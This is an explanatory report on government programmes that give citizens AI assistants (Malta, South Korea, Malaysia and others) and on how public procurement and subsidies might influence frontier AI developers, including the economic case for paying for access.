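# Public provision of AI assistants to citizens, and government purchasing as a way to influence frontier AI developers

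## What does it mean for a government to provide or buy AI, and how could that influence developers?

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and answers questions, drafts text, analyses documents or carries out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous quantities of text until it can respond usefully to almost any request. An assistant that can also search, edit files, run code and operate other software over many steps with little supervision is called an "agent".

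A government can provide AI to the public by paying for, commissioning or running an assistant that residents use for free or at low cost. It can also buy AI for its own employees through procurement, the process by which public bodies buy goods and services under their own rules and contracts. Either way, a small group of companies gains public money or a large number of users. A government might be able to use this position to influence what those companies charge, what they disclose about their models, how they test models before release, and which uses they refuse to allow.

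### The developers and how they earn money

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. These companies keep the weights of their best models private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish strong open-weight models, which a government or domestic firm can adapt and run on its own computers.

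Advertising and subscriptions are two of the three main ways frontier developers make money from an assistant. Companies may show advertisements to users who pay nothing. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users and advertising sales running at $1 billion a year in August. By early December the yearly rate was $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though that figure extrapolates from a holiday shopping peak. Other users subscribe. Claude's standard individual plan costs $20 a month, and plans with higher usage limits cost $100 or $200.

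The third source of income is usage, which developers measure in tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. Developers charge separately for the tokens a customer sends in and the tokens the model produces, and they charge more for stronger models. In *Anthropic*, the investment research firm Sacra lists prices ranging from $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 to $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. At those rates, a job that reads 100,000 tokens of case files and writes a 10,000-token report costs 30 cents on the cheaper model and $1.50 on the more expensive one.

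When customers pay by use, their spending can rise without any new users, because an agent may call the model many times to finish one job. Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and the rest from subscriptions, according to Sacra. But customers who pay by use have not necessarily promised to keep paying. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes this revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

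These companies consider more than revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A government that offers such a company money to change its models cannot assume that the company will decide on price alone.

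### Providing AI to residents and buying it for staff

Public provision takes three forms, and they differ mainly in who controls the model.

A government can buy subscriptions from a frontier developer and give them out. Malta does this for citizens who complete a course in using AI, under an arrangement OpenAI (2026) announced in May. The government is a bulk customer, while the developer still runs the service and decides how the model behaves.

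A government can instead commission a service from domestic firms. South Korea has done this with free assistants from teams under SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, which are due to open on December 15, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The government writes the specification and picks the suppliers. Koh (2026) explains in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* that the government partly wants to depend less on foreign companies that can raise fees or end a service as they please.

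A government can also build a public model, by having a state body train it or by funding a university or laboratory to do so. The government or the institution it funds then chooses the training data, the model's rules of conduct and the terms on which others may use it. The project needs computers and engineers for as long as the model is in use, because a model that nobody improves soon falls behind. Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper, but the government then controls only the finished service, not the original training.

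Buying AI for public employees differs from providing it to citizens, even when the product is nearly the same. If a tax official uses ChatGPT at work, residents gain only if the tax office serves them better. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the largest arrangement of this kind, an agreement with the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, federal bodies pay half the usual price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, so about 23 million public workers are eligible. Far fewer use it so far, since only a little over a million had access to ChatGPT under earlier agreements.

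Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that the state agreed to similar terms in December, some months after a comparable deal for Claude. Because the licence is free and usage is only discounted, OpenAI's income from these customers depends on how much work officials give the assistant.

### How a public purchase works

The details vary by country, and most of the terms used here come from the United States. An agency generally starts by identifying something it needs. It then publishes a solicitation, often called a request for proposals, which describes the need and invites companies to bid by a closing date. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) notes that an agency may skip the competition and make a "sole-source" purchase if it believes only one supplier can provide the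 product. In both cases, the supplier must meet the quality standards the law sets for all suppliers, plus any requirements the agency adds for that purchase.

Those demands can be either floors or discriminators. A floor is a condition that a bidder must meet to be eligible. A discriminator is an optional feature that improves a bidder's score. Suppose an agency wants developers to let the government test their models before release. A developer that refuses cannot win the contract if testing is a floor. If testing is a discriminator, the developer can still bid, but at a disadvantage to any rival that took part.

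Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the gentler-looking discriminator is often the more powerful tool at first, because companies adjust to it before anyone announces a requirement. Her paper *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) adds that preferences tend to harden into requirements. The federal scheme for vetting cloud services began as guidance for agencies, but companies soon had to meet it in practice to sell to them. South Korea set a floor from the start. Its call for bids required 50% domestic models, according to *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026).

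After scoring the bids, the agency awards a contract that binds the supplier to the agency's requirements. Agencies often reuse standard contract clauses instead of writing new ones. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 150 American state and local agencies led by the city of San José, has written a set for AI. These clauses require a supplier to keep an accurate fact sheet on its system, explain how the system generates its outputs and show that it manages bias.

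A developer can face government terms without signing a government contract. Agencies often buy frontier models inside another company's product, so a clause that bound only the main contractor would often miss the developer. A flow-down clause solves this by requiring the main contractor to pass the term on to its subcontractors. The US Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI, for instance, flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Even without a flow-down clause, a main contractor that has certified something about its AI has good reason to demand the same assurance from the model's developer.

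If a contractor breaches its contract, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a contractor can also be liable for a false certification if it concerns something "material", meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. But the agency has to notice a breach first, which can be difficult. Polsky and Doty describe a seller of AI translation software that called its accuracy figures proprietary and would not reveal them to an agency that was trying to compare it with competing bidders.

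A supplier has weaker protections when selling to the government than in an ordinary commercial deal. The US government may terminate a contract because it no longer wants it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that a contractor that thinks the government is breaking the terms usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Some military AI agreements use a special type of contract that the main federal purchasing rules don't cover, so the parties have only the protections they negotiated.

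### How a purchase condition differs from a regulation

Unlike a regulation, which binds every company within its scope, a purchase condition binds only the parties to the contract and any subcontractors or suppliers to whom it is passed down. A developer that sells nothing to government, directly or indirectly, can ignore it.

Purchasing also differs from regulation in that it requires the company's consent. A regulator needs authority from the legislature, but companies don't have to agree. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* rests on the point that the military chooses what to buy and companies choose what to sell. In practice, companies may have less freedom to refuse. Tillipman observes that the US government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to all other federal business. She writes that contractors lobby and litigate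 over terms but seldom walk away.

Government purchasing also gives the public less chance to object than regulation does. US agencies normally publish a draft regulation and take public comments, and people affected by the final rule can challenge it in court. The people best placed to object to a purchase are those who took part in it. A bidder can protest the terms of a solicitation or the choice of winner, and a contractor can dispute how the government applies a clause. A resident affected by the system may never see the clause. This is a large part of why Tillipman calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

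Purchasing does give governments flexibility. An agency can write a condition into its next solicitation without waiting for a new law, and the parties can amend it when the technology changes, though they can also quietly drop it. Governments can use more than one approach at once. California signed its discounted ChatGPT deal only weeks after suing OpenAI.

### Four channels of influence

The most obvious way a government can influence a developer is by being a large customer. A developer that would lose a lot of revenue if the government left may lower its prices or accept terms it dislikes. Economists call this advantage buyer power. The developer can gain the advantage instead if the government is locked in, meaning it depends on one supplier because switching has become costly. Free subscriptions for residents may even strengthen the developer's position by bringing it users who stay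 after the public money stops.

A government can use contract conditions to change the product itself. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that procurement can shape the design of a military system before anyone deploys it, whereas a legal review of a weapon mostly assesses whether a finished system is lawful to use. A public purchase would have more influence if it had spillovers, meaning effects on what the firm sells to other customers or on other firms. Polsky and Doty expect spillovers because technology companies dislike making a different product for each jurisdiction, but a developer could also build a separate government version and leave the commercial one unchanged. A condition can also loosen a model's safeguards as easily as tighten them. The open questions are therefore whether conditions in public contracts change what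 firms sell to everyone else, and what the US government has asked AI developers to change so far.

A government can also buy from a smaller company instead of a frontier developer. The contract gives that company income, users and a reference for future customers, and over time it may become good enough to put competitive pressure on the frontier developers. It may also become a protected supplier that nobody would choose without the subsidy. The best guide to which outcome is more likely is how public purchasing has affected innovation, prices and competition in other industries.

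The last channel, competition from a public option, needs no contract with a frontier developer. A public option is a publicly run or commissioned service that competes with private ones without replacing them. If residents have a decent free assistant, a private developer that raises its prices or handles their data carelessly risks losing them. This puts pressure on developers only if people would actually switch, so the public service's quality matters as much as its price. A publicly run assistant could serve its own users well without putting such pressure on private developers.

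## What have governments given their citizens so far, and on what terms?

Malta, Malaysia and Singapore offer people a temporary subscription to commercial AI tools, tied to a training course. South Korea is about to launch free assistants built by domestic firms, and the United States runs a narrower chatbot that answers questions about federal services. Only South Korea has published a condition on how suppliers build their models, and it concerns the models' origin, not their safety.

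### Malta's year of free access

Malta's programme, AI għal Kulħadd ("AI for All"), opened in May 2026. Residents aged 14 and over can take part, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026), and OpenAI says Maltese citizens living abroad can too. Participants take three short courses, on the basics of AI, AI in everyday life and AI for learning, lasting about two hours in total. Those who complete all three get a certificate and a free year of either ChatGPT Plus (a paid version of ChatGPT) or Microsoft 365 Personal (office software that includes the Copilot assistant). The University of Malta developed the courses, and a state agency, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, distributes the subscriptions.

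In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people registered, and 15,839 of them finished and received a subscription. By November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to figures the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, gave parliament (Illum, *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). The number who finished equals roughly 5.6% of Malta's population of about 574,000. The rate among eligible people is harder to calculate, because the population figure includes children under 14, who can't enrol, and leaves out citizens abroad, who can.

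This is a respectable result for a voluntary course less than six months old, but it falls far short of bringing ChatGPT Plus to "all Maltese citizens", as OpenAI described the partnership. Sign-ups also fell from about 4,000 a week in the first seven weeks to about 1,200 a week between July and November, if the two sets of figures count the same thing.

The course requirement probably explains part of the gap. About a third of applicants had not finished the course by November, though some may still be taking it. The requirement limits the state's spending and teaches new users something about the technology's weaknesses before they rely on it. It may also exclude the people who would gain most from help, since those who find computers difficult are less likely to complete a course about AI.

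Schembri's figures don't show how many people chose ChatGPT over Microsoft's product, how often they use it, or how many were already paying for an assistant. For that last group, the government has taken over an existing bill without widening access. The first free subscriptions run out in mid-2027, when Malta will have to renew them or leave users to pay for themselves.

### The agreement Malta will not publish

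On October 14, the opposition MP Darren Carabott asked Schembri to give parliament a copy of the government's agreement with OpenAI. Schembri refused, in a reply published on November 3, because the document contains confidential and commercially sensitive information. He offered to let Carabott read it in person if Carabott kept the contents confidential. As Illum points out, the reply did not include the price, the commercial terms or either side's obligations.

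The public therefore can't tell whether Malta pays the normal price, what OpenAI may do with Maltese users' conversations, or whether the government made any requests about the model itself. Carabott could find out but couldn't use the answers in a debate.

OpenAI has an understandable reason to keep the price secret, since other governments would benefit from using it as the starting point for their own negotiations. Malta could still publish each side's obligations and redact the commercial figures. OpenAI has also announced a price elsewhere, for the half-price usage it offers US federal agencies.

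The secrecy matters beyond Malta because OpenAI presents the deal as an example for other countries. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for working with governments, said, "Where Malta leads, I hope others will follow." Governments that want to copy the course and the free year can't use Malta's contract as a guide.

### South Korea's free assistants

South Korea's AI for All is open to anyone in the country, with no course required. In July, the government told potential bidders that each operator must offer a general chatbot that can answer questions, search for information and draft documents, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. Each must also offer an agent for public services, designed to tell people about services they may need, check whether they qualify and apply on their behalf. The essential functions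 of both must be free and without usage limits. Operators may charge for specialised or advanced features, or fund them with advertising.

Six groups applied, and on August 28 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose three, led by the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao. At the applicants' request, the ministry didn't publish the scores or rankings (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*).

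The three services differ mainly in how people will reach them. Kakao is putting its assistant inside its messaging app, KakaoTalk, so users won't need to install anything. KT is building a service called Ieum that combines a general agent with public services, education, finance and shopping. SK Telecom plans agents that work by phone call and text message, for people who struggle with apps and websites. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reports that Kakao is aiming for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027. South Korea has about 52 million people, so the first target is roughly a tenth of the population, and a December 15 launch would give Kakao about two weeks to reach it.

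The state's main contribution this year is 512 Nvidia B200 processors, chips used to train and run AI models. Nam describes 512 as the total for all three consortia, which fits the ministry's proposal in July to give 256 to the highest-ranked operator and 128 to each of the other two. The ministry said it might adjust the split according to the companies' needs and scores.

A ministry official told bidders that 512 processors would be enough because the companies were building services on existing models, which takes less hardware than developing new ones. Those processors cover development, but running the services for millions of people is a separate expense, and the government will pay only part of it from 2027. The government has more hardware to draw on. 최 (2026), in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*, reports that in 2027 it will distribute processors equivalent to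 23,688 B200s among its AI programmes.

### Quotas for Korean models

At least half of the model use in each service must come from Korean models that meet the government's standard of independence, which includes training a model from scratch rather than adapting someone else's. To support a wider range of domestic developers, the government requires at least 30% to come from Korean models that other companies developed. Operators can use foreign models only for functions that are hard to provide with Korean ones, such as difficult reasoning or work that combines text with images or sound.

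In July the ministry was considering measuring these shares by the tokens each model produces. If SK Telecom's service produced 100 million tokens in a day, at least 50 million would have to come from qualifying Korean models, and at least 30 million from Korean models that SK Telecom didn't make. The same tokens can count towards both quotas, so an operator with no model of its own could meet both by using another Korean company's qualifying model for half its output.

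This measure counts the length of an answer regardless of its difficulty, so an operator could send its hardest questions to a foreign model and still comply if those answers made up a small enough share of the total. Dependence on foreign developers could then persist in the tasks where their lead is greatest.

The 30% rule seems to have spread the work among more developers. SK Telecom will mainly use its own A.X K2 model and KT its own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, but both also plan to use models from the smaller companies Upstage and Motif Technologies. LG AI Research will supply models to both SK Telecom and Kakao. The suppliers gain access to users they would have struggled to reach alone.

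The same rule helped deter Naver, one of the country's strongest candidates. Naver runs Korea's largest mobile platform, has its own model, HyperCLOVA X, and already offers free AI services. It considered joining but decided to concentrate on its existing business. Nam reports that Naver worried about the tight schedule and the obligation to use other companies' models, which would limit the return on its investment. Naver had also suffered a setback in January, when the government dropped it from a separate project to develop national models because of doubts about how independent HyperCLOVA X's data was.

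In addition to these minimum requirements, an official said that a consortium including a Korean maker of AI chips could earn extra points for its contribution to the domestic industry. Two of the winning consortia include one. KT's has Rebellions, and Kakao's has FuriosaAI. The scores are unpublished, so it is impossible to know whether the extra points affected the result.

### Whether the Korean services are ready

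The ministry said on December 2 that the operators were doing final reviews before the launch, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). The services have had little public testing. The government planned a trial version for September, then moved it to October. As of December 1, the operators were running the trial for people connected with the services, according to 송's *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (2026).

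Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the cabinet that the technology had reached about 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports this without naming a test or the products Bae had in mind, so it is hard to know what the missing 10% consists of. Bae also said that the services might not be finished until the end of 2027. The plan is to focus on the chatbot this year and add specialised agents next year, such as ones that book train tickets or alert people to benefits. Bae nevertheless expects the service to include some agent functions connected to government systems.

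The government intends to judge the operators mostly by how many people use their services. In July an official said that the performance users experience mattered more than benchmark scores, and suggested replacing an operator if a yearly review found that very few people used its service. This protects the state from funding a product nobody wants, but it also gives operators much the same incentive as a commercial developer to keep people coming back. User numbers are also weak evidence of whether the answers are accurate or the agent acts safely.

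Safety terms came late. In September the ministry included privacy and security measures in its preparations for the launch, according to Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services*. On November 26, less than three weeks before the launch, the agency managing the project was still in talks with the three consortia about privacy, security and safeguards against improper behaviour by the AI. The government had already chosen its suppliers, so no bidder could have lost the contract by refusing a safeguard negotiated at this stage.

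The terms on personal data are clearer. The operators store users' data and are responsible if it leaks. They may use it to improve their services if the user consents or if they first remove identifying information. The government says it will closely monitor how they handle it. AsiaOne reports that President Lee Jae-myung has defended the project on national security grounds and pointed to a breach in which Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, played a part. Lee wants Koreans to manage and use their own data, though in practice Korean companies will do most of the managing.

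Lee has also suggested paying people a "data dividend", on top of the free service, for sharing records of how they use it. The argument is that the assistants improve as people use them, so users should share in the benefit. The government is considering this along with vouchers, both to attract users and to make the three operators compete for them, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). A dividend would help the Korean services compete with foreign assistants that people already know. It would also encourage people to share more personal information, and those with the least money would have the strongest reason to do so.

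### Shorter subscriptions in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's scheme resembles Malta's but is only for young adults. In July, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim promised free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). The programme opened on August 30 as AI Untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People"). Participants must pass six modules on a government website, covering subjects such as generative AI, agents and online safety, to get three months of free access to selected tools.

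The first tools came from three companies, according to *馬來西亞推「全民AI」計畫 青年完訓享三個月免費工具* (何, 2026). The Malaysian company YTL AI Labs offered its ILMUchat assistant, Google offered Gemini Enterprise, and the Chinese company Alibaba offered Wonderclip and MuleRun. *【2027预算案】 青年免费订阅AI计划扩大 新增10万名额涵盖ChatGPT* (黄, 2026) reports that Anwar's 2027 budget, in October, added another 100,000 places and extended the scheme to ChatGPT and other applications. Anwar said the response had been enthusiastic. Even if people take up all 200,000 places, the scheme will reach about 0.6% of Malaysia's roughly 34 million people.

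It isn't clear how much of this the Malaysian state pays for. The government describes the tools as coming from its "technology partners", and a company has good commercial reasons to give young people a free trial. SoyaCincau's *AI Untuk Rakyat* (2026) gives the normal price of three months of ILMUchat Pro as 150 ringgit. For a domestic company competing with Gemini and ChatGPT, reaching many thousands of new users may be worth more than the fees it gives up.

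Because Malaysia uses several suppliers, users can compare products, and the government can drop one supplier without closing the programme. But three months is a short time, and the government has little to bargain with if the companies are giving the subscriptions away.

In Singapore's February 2026 budget, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised six months of free access to premium AI tools for Singaporeans who take selected AI courses. The offer is part of the country's effort to retrain its workforce, so it is closer to a training benefit than a general public service.

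### Estonia's schools

Estonia started with pupils, through a programme called AI Leap that began in the 2025 school year. The original plan was to give AI tools to about 20,000 pupils in the last years of secondary school and train 3,000 teachers. The first product the government announced was ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for educational institutions. The state and private companies jointly fund the programme. OpenAI says it also works with Greece's education system.

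A government can make more specific demands of an AI company through a school programme than through a general subscription. Teachers can see whether an assistant helps pupils learn or just does their homework, and a ministry can ask for a product that behaves differently in class. But a whole year group also learns to use one company's product, which may matter more to that company than the fee.

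### Two national deals that did not happen

In May 2025, many news outlets wrongly reported that the United Arab Emirates would give every resident a free ChatGPT Plus subscription. The reports grew out of OpenAI's announcement of a large data centre project in the country, which said that the UAE would "enable ChatGPT nationwide" but did not promise anyone a free subscription. A year later, OpenAI called its agreement with Malta a "world's first partnership" to give ChatGPT Plus to all of a country's citizens, which it could hardly have done if the UAE already had such a scheme.

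In August 2025, The Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving everyone in the UK access to ChatGPT Plus. This could have cost as much as £2 billion. According to the newspaper's sources, Kyle never took the idea very seriously, and no deal followed. Malta could try a national subscription partly because its population is less than a hundredth of Britain's.

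### America.gov

The US government launched America.gov, an AI chatbot, in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner. Anyone can ask it about federal benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. It draws its answers from more than 29,000 official sources and cites them, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). People can also upload a PDF from the federal government and ask what it means, or speak their questions in English, Spanish or French.

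At launch the service could only provide information. It could explain which documents a retirement claim requires, but it couldn't submit the claim. South Korea's agents are supposed to carry out tasks like this, which would make them more useful but also make their mistakes more serious.

America.gov can't replace ChatGPT or Claude because people can't use it to draft a job application or learn statistics. Its narrow scope makes it easier to supervise, since officials can check an answer about passport fees against the official page but have no comparable reference for most of what people ask a general assistant.

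### Conditions on how models are built and tested

South Korea's independence standard is the only published term in these programmes that concerns how a model is made. It rewards developers for training their own models but doesn't require them to look for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine a model before release, or disclose safety test results. The standard applies to Korean companies, so no frontier developer has had to change anything to meet it. If the programme affects OpenAI or Google, it will be by taking users from them.

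In Malta and Malaysia, almost all the published conditions apply to residents, who must complete a course before they get anything. Malta's contract may contain terms on data or safety, but the government has refused to publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI keeps to them. America.gov is limited in what it can do and has a defined set of official sources, but these conditions apply only to the finished service and not to Google's underlying model. These programmes show that governments can get large numbers of people to use an assistant, or at least to sign up for one. So far, these governments have not publicly used those numbers to ask a frontier developer for a safer model.

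### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who is eligible | Product | Who pays | How long | What the state asked of suppliers | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta: AI għal Kulħadd | Residents aged 14 and over, and citizens abroad, after three courses | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal | Free to users; the state's payment is secret | One year | Unpublished | About 50,000 applicants and 32,000 finishers by November 2026 |
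| South Korea: AI for All | Anyone in the country | Chatbots and agents from the SK Telecom, KT and Kakao consortia | Operators, with 512 state processors in 2026 and a state contribution to running costs from 2027 | Ongoing | At least 50% Korean models and 30% from other Korean firms; free basic functions without usage limits | Opens December 15, 2026 |
| Malaysia: AI Untuk Rakyat | People aged 18 to 30, after six modules | ILMUchat, Gemini Enterprise and Alibaba tools, with ChatGPT to follow | Free to users; the state's share is unclear | Three months | No published condition on models | Not known; 200,000 places announced |
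| Singapore | Citizens who take selected AI courses | Premium AI tools | The state | Six months | Not known | Not known |
| Estonia: AI Leap | Secondary pupils and their teachers | ChatGPT Edu and other tools | The state and private companies | While in the school programme | Not known | First-year plan of 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers |
| United States: America.gov | Anyone | Chatbot for federal services, built with Google | Free to users; Google's terms are not known | Ongoing | Answers drawn from official sources | Not known |

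## Is there an economic case for the state to pay for everyone's access?

To justify a subsidy on economic grounds, a government has to show that people would otherwise use AI too little, given what it costs to provide. Showing that AI is very useful isn't enough. If an assistant that costs $20 a month saves someone several hours of work, that person already has a good reason to buy it, and a government that pays instead mostly shifts the cost to taxpayers.

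Economists have several standard reasons for a state to pay for access to a product. Some of the benefits may go to people other than the user, the price may be higher than the cost of serving one more user, or people may not know what the product is worth until they try it. A government may also be able to buy more cheaply than individuals can. These reasons all apply to AI to some extent. But most people with an internet connection can already use an assistant for free, so a government that buys everyone a subscription pays for a lot of use that would have happened anyway. The evidence is better for helping people who don't yet use AI, and for combining access with teaching.

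### Benefits to other people

Economists call a benefit to someone outside a transaction a positive externality. Suppose that using an assistant to prepare for a hospital appointment costs $8, is worth $5 to the patient and saves the doctor $6 of time. The total benefit of $11 exceeds the cost, but the patient won't pay $8 for something worth $5 to them. A subsidy of a little over $3 would make it worth paying for.

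One person's use of AI could benefit others in many ways. If it helps people fill in their tax forms properly, for instance, the tax office has less to correct. But users keep much of the benefit themselves. When a family uses AI to plan its holiday in ten minutes instead of two hours, the time saved doesn't help its neighbours. The economists Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied the browsing histories of more than 200,000 American households before and after ChatGPT's launch. According to UCLA Anderson Review's account, people use AI to get through online tasks faster and then take up other activities.

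Some uses of AI assistants leave other people worse off. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study in which stronger models negotiated better prices, while people with weaker models didn't realise they were at a disadvantage. A lower price for the buyer is a loss for the seller, so if the state gave both sides a stronger model, much of the advantage would cancel out. There is still a fairness argument for ensuring that poorer people don't always have the weaker model.

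The right subsidy for each use depends on how much people other than the user gain from it, which must vary greatly between a correct tax return and a faster holiday booking. This argument therefore supports paying for particular uses more than it supports spending the same $240 a year on everyone.

### Prices above the cost of serving another user

A frontier developer spends a great deal to train a model and much less to serve each additional user. To recover what it spent on training, it has to charge more than the cost of serving each additional user. As a result, some people go without the product even though they value it at more than the cost of serving them.

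The gap between the price of a subscription and the cost of serving a subscriber can be large. Suppose someone asks an assistant four questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens each. At the usage prices Sacra lists, a month of those answers costs about 60 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and $3 on Fable 5.1, leaving out the text the user sends. If this person values a subscription at $10 a month, they won't pay $20 for it, even though serving them would cost $3 at most. Society loses at least $7 of benefit a month. A government could prevent the loss by paying the developer a lump sum to give everyone access.

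This describes a light user, though, and free versions already serve light users fairly well. Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures reported by New England Public Media (2026). The remaining loss comes from the difference between the free and paid versions. Free users may have weaker models, lower usage limits or advertisements. Developers have a reason to keep some difference, because nobody would pay if the free version were just as good. Someone who would benefit slightly from an upgrade goes without it, but they lose far less than they would if they had no assistant at all.

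The argument also fails for the heaviest users. Someone who runs agents all day could cost a developer more than the $20 they pay. If the state covers the subscription, it may encourage use that isn't worth the computing power it takes.

### Buying in bulk

A government that buys for a whole country can expect a discount. The developer saves on advertising and billing, and may accept a lower price now in the hope of lock-in later. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, compares Malta's deal to the way Amazon and Microsoft built their cloud businesses, by "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked".

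The abandoned British idea gives a rough sense of the discount a government might hope for. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* calculates that a subscription for all 68 million people in the UK would cost more than £10 billion at list price. The Guardian's figure was at most £2 billion, so whoever produced it must have assumed either that the discount would be around 80% or that many people wouldn't take up the offer.

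A discount lowers the cost of a subsidy, but the subsidy can still cost more than it is worth. If a resident is happy with the free version and would value the paid one at an extra $20 a year, then even at 80% off the government would pay $48 a year for a $20 benefit.

### Learning by use

People often can't tell how useful an assistant is until they have used one for their own work, so they may turn down one that would have been worth the price. A temporary subsidy could correct this mistake.

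There is good evidence that trying an AI assistant makes people more likely to use one later. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave writing tasks to 453 professionals with degrees and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group finished 40% faster and produced work that was 18% better. Two weeks later they were twice as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT in their jobs, and two months later 1.6 times as likely.

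That experiment took place when ChatGPT was new and few people had tried it. A similar offer would probably have less effect today, since many people have already formed an opinion of it and the rest can try it for free. Those who still haven't are probably held back by something other than price.

Some people who don't use AI could just need someone to show them how. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed Danish workers and found that men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to use AI chatbots, but that the gap was smaller where employers offered training. They also matched the surveys to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours. If a government gets more people to use AI, it may not see an effect on wages for some time.

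### The cost of each new user in Malta

ChatGPT Plus has a list price of $240 a year. At that price, subscriptions for all of Malta's roughly 574,000 residents, including children too young to enrol, would cost about $138 million a year. Subscriptions for the 32,000 people who had finished the course by November would cost about $7.7 million a year if all of them chose ChatGPT over Microsoft's product. The price Malta pays is unknown.

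The cost per person who wouldn't otherwise have used AI also matters more than the cost per subscription. If half of the people who finish the course already used a free assistant, Malta would pay for two subscriptions to gain one new user, at a combined list price of $480. If three-quarters did, each new user would cost $960. Malta hasn't published the real share, but people who choose to take an AI course are probably more interested in AI than other people are.

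Surveys elsewhere suggest the share could be high. In Estonia, 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for their studies by early 2024, more than a year before the national programme began, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. South Korea's government estimates that about 23 million people, or 44.5% of the population, use generative AI.

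Existing users do gain something from an upgrade, especially if they need AI for work. In a survey of over 2,000 Americans by the research group Epoch AI, people whose employers paid for a subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans, and people who paid for themselves fell in between. The subscriptions may not have caused this difference, since people who need AI for their jobs have more reason to get one. But half of Americans who use AI for work rely only on free access or their own subscriptions, according to a March 2026 Ipsos poll. A subsidy might help some of them, such as self-employed people who can't yet tell whether the paid version would earn back its cost.

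When Malta's first free subscriptions run out in mid-2027, users will have to pay the list price of $20 a month to keep the paid version. If nearly everyone returns to the free version instead, most of them probably valued the upgrade at less than that.

### How many people South Korea's processors can serve

South Korea's contribution is mainly computing power, so its costs depend on how much each person uses. In the Korea Times article *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, Nam (2026) estimates how many people 256 Nvidia B200 processors could serve.

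In Nvidia's tests, one B200 processor produces about 10,000 output tokens a second when it runs Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters. At that rate, 256 processors produce 2.56 million tokens a second, or about 221 billion a day. Nam assumes that each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, or 2,000 tokens a day. The processors could serve about 110 million people a day if questions arrived evenly around the clock. People tend to ask at the same times, so Nam assumes that demand at the busiest moment is six times the average, which reduces the number of daily users to 18.4 million.

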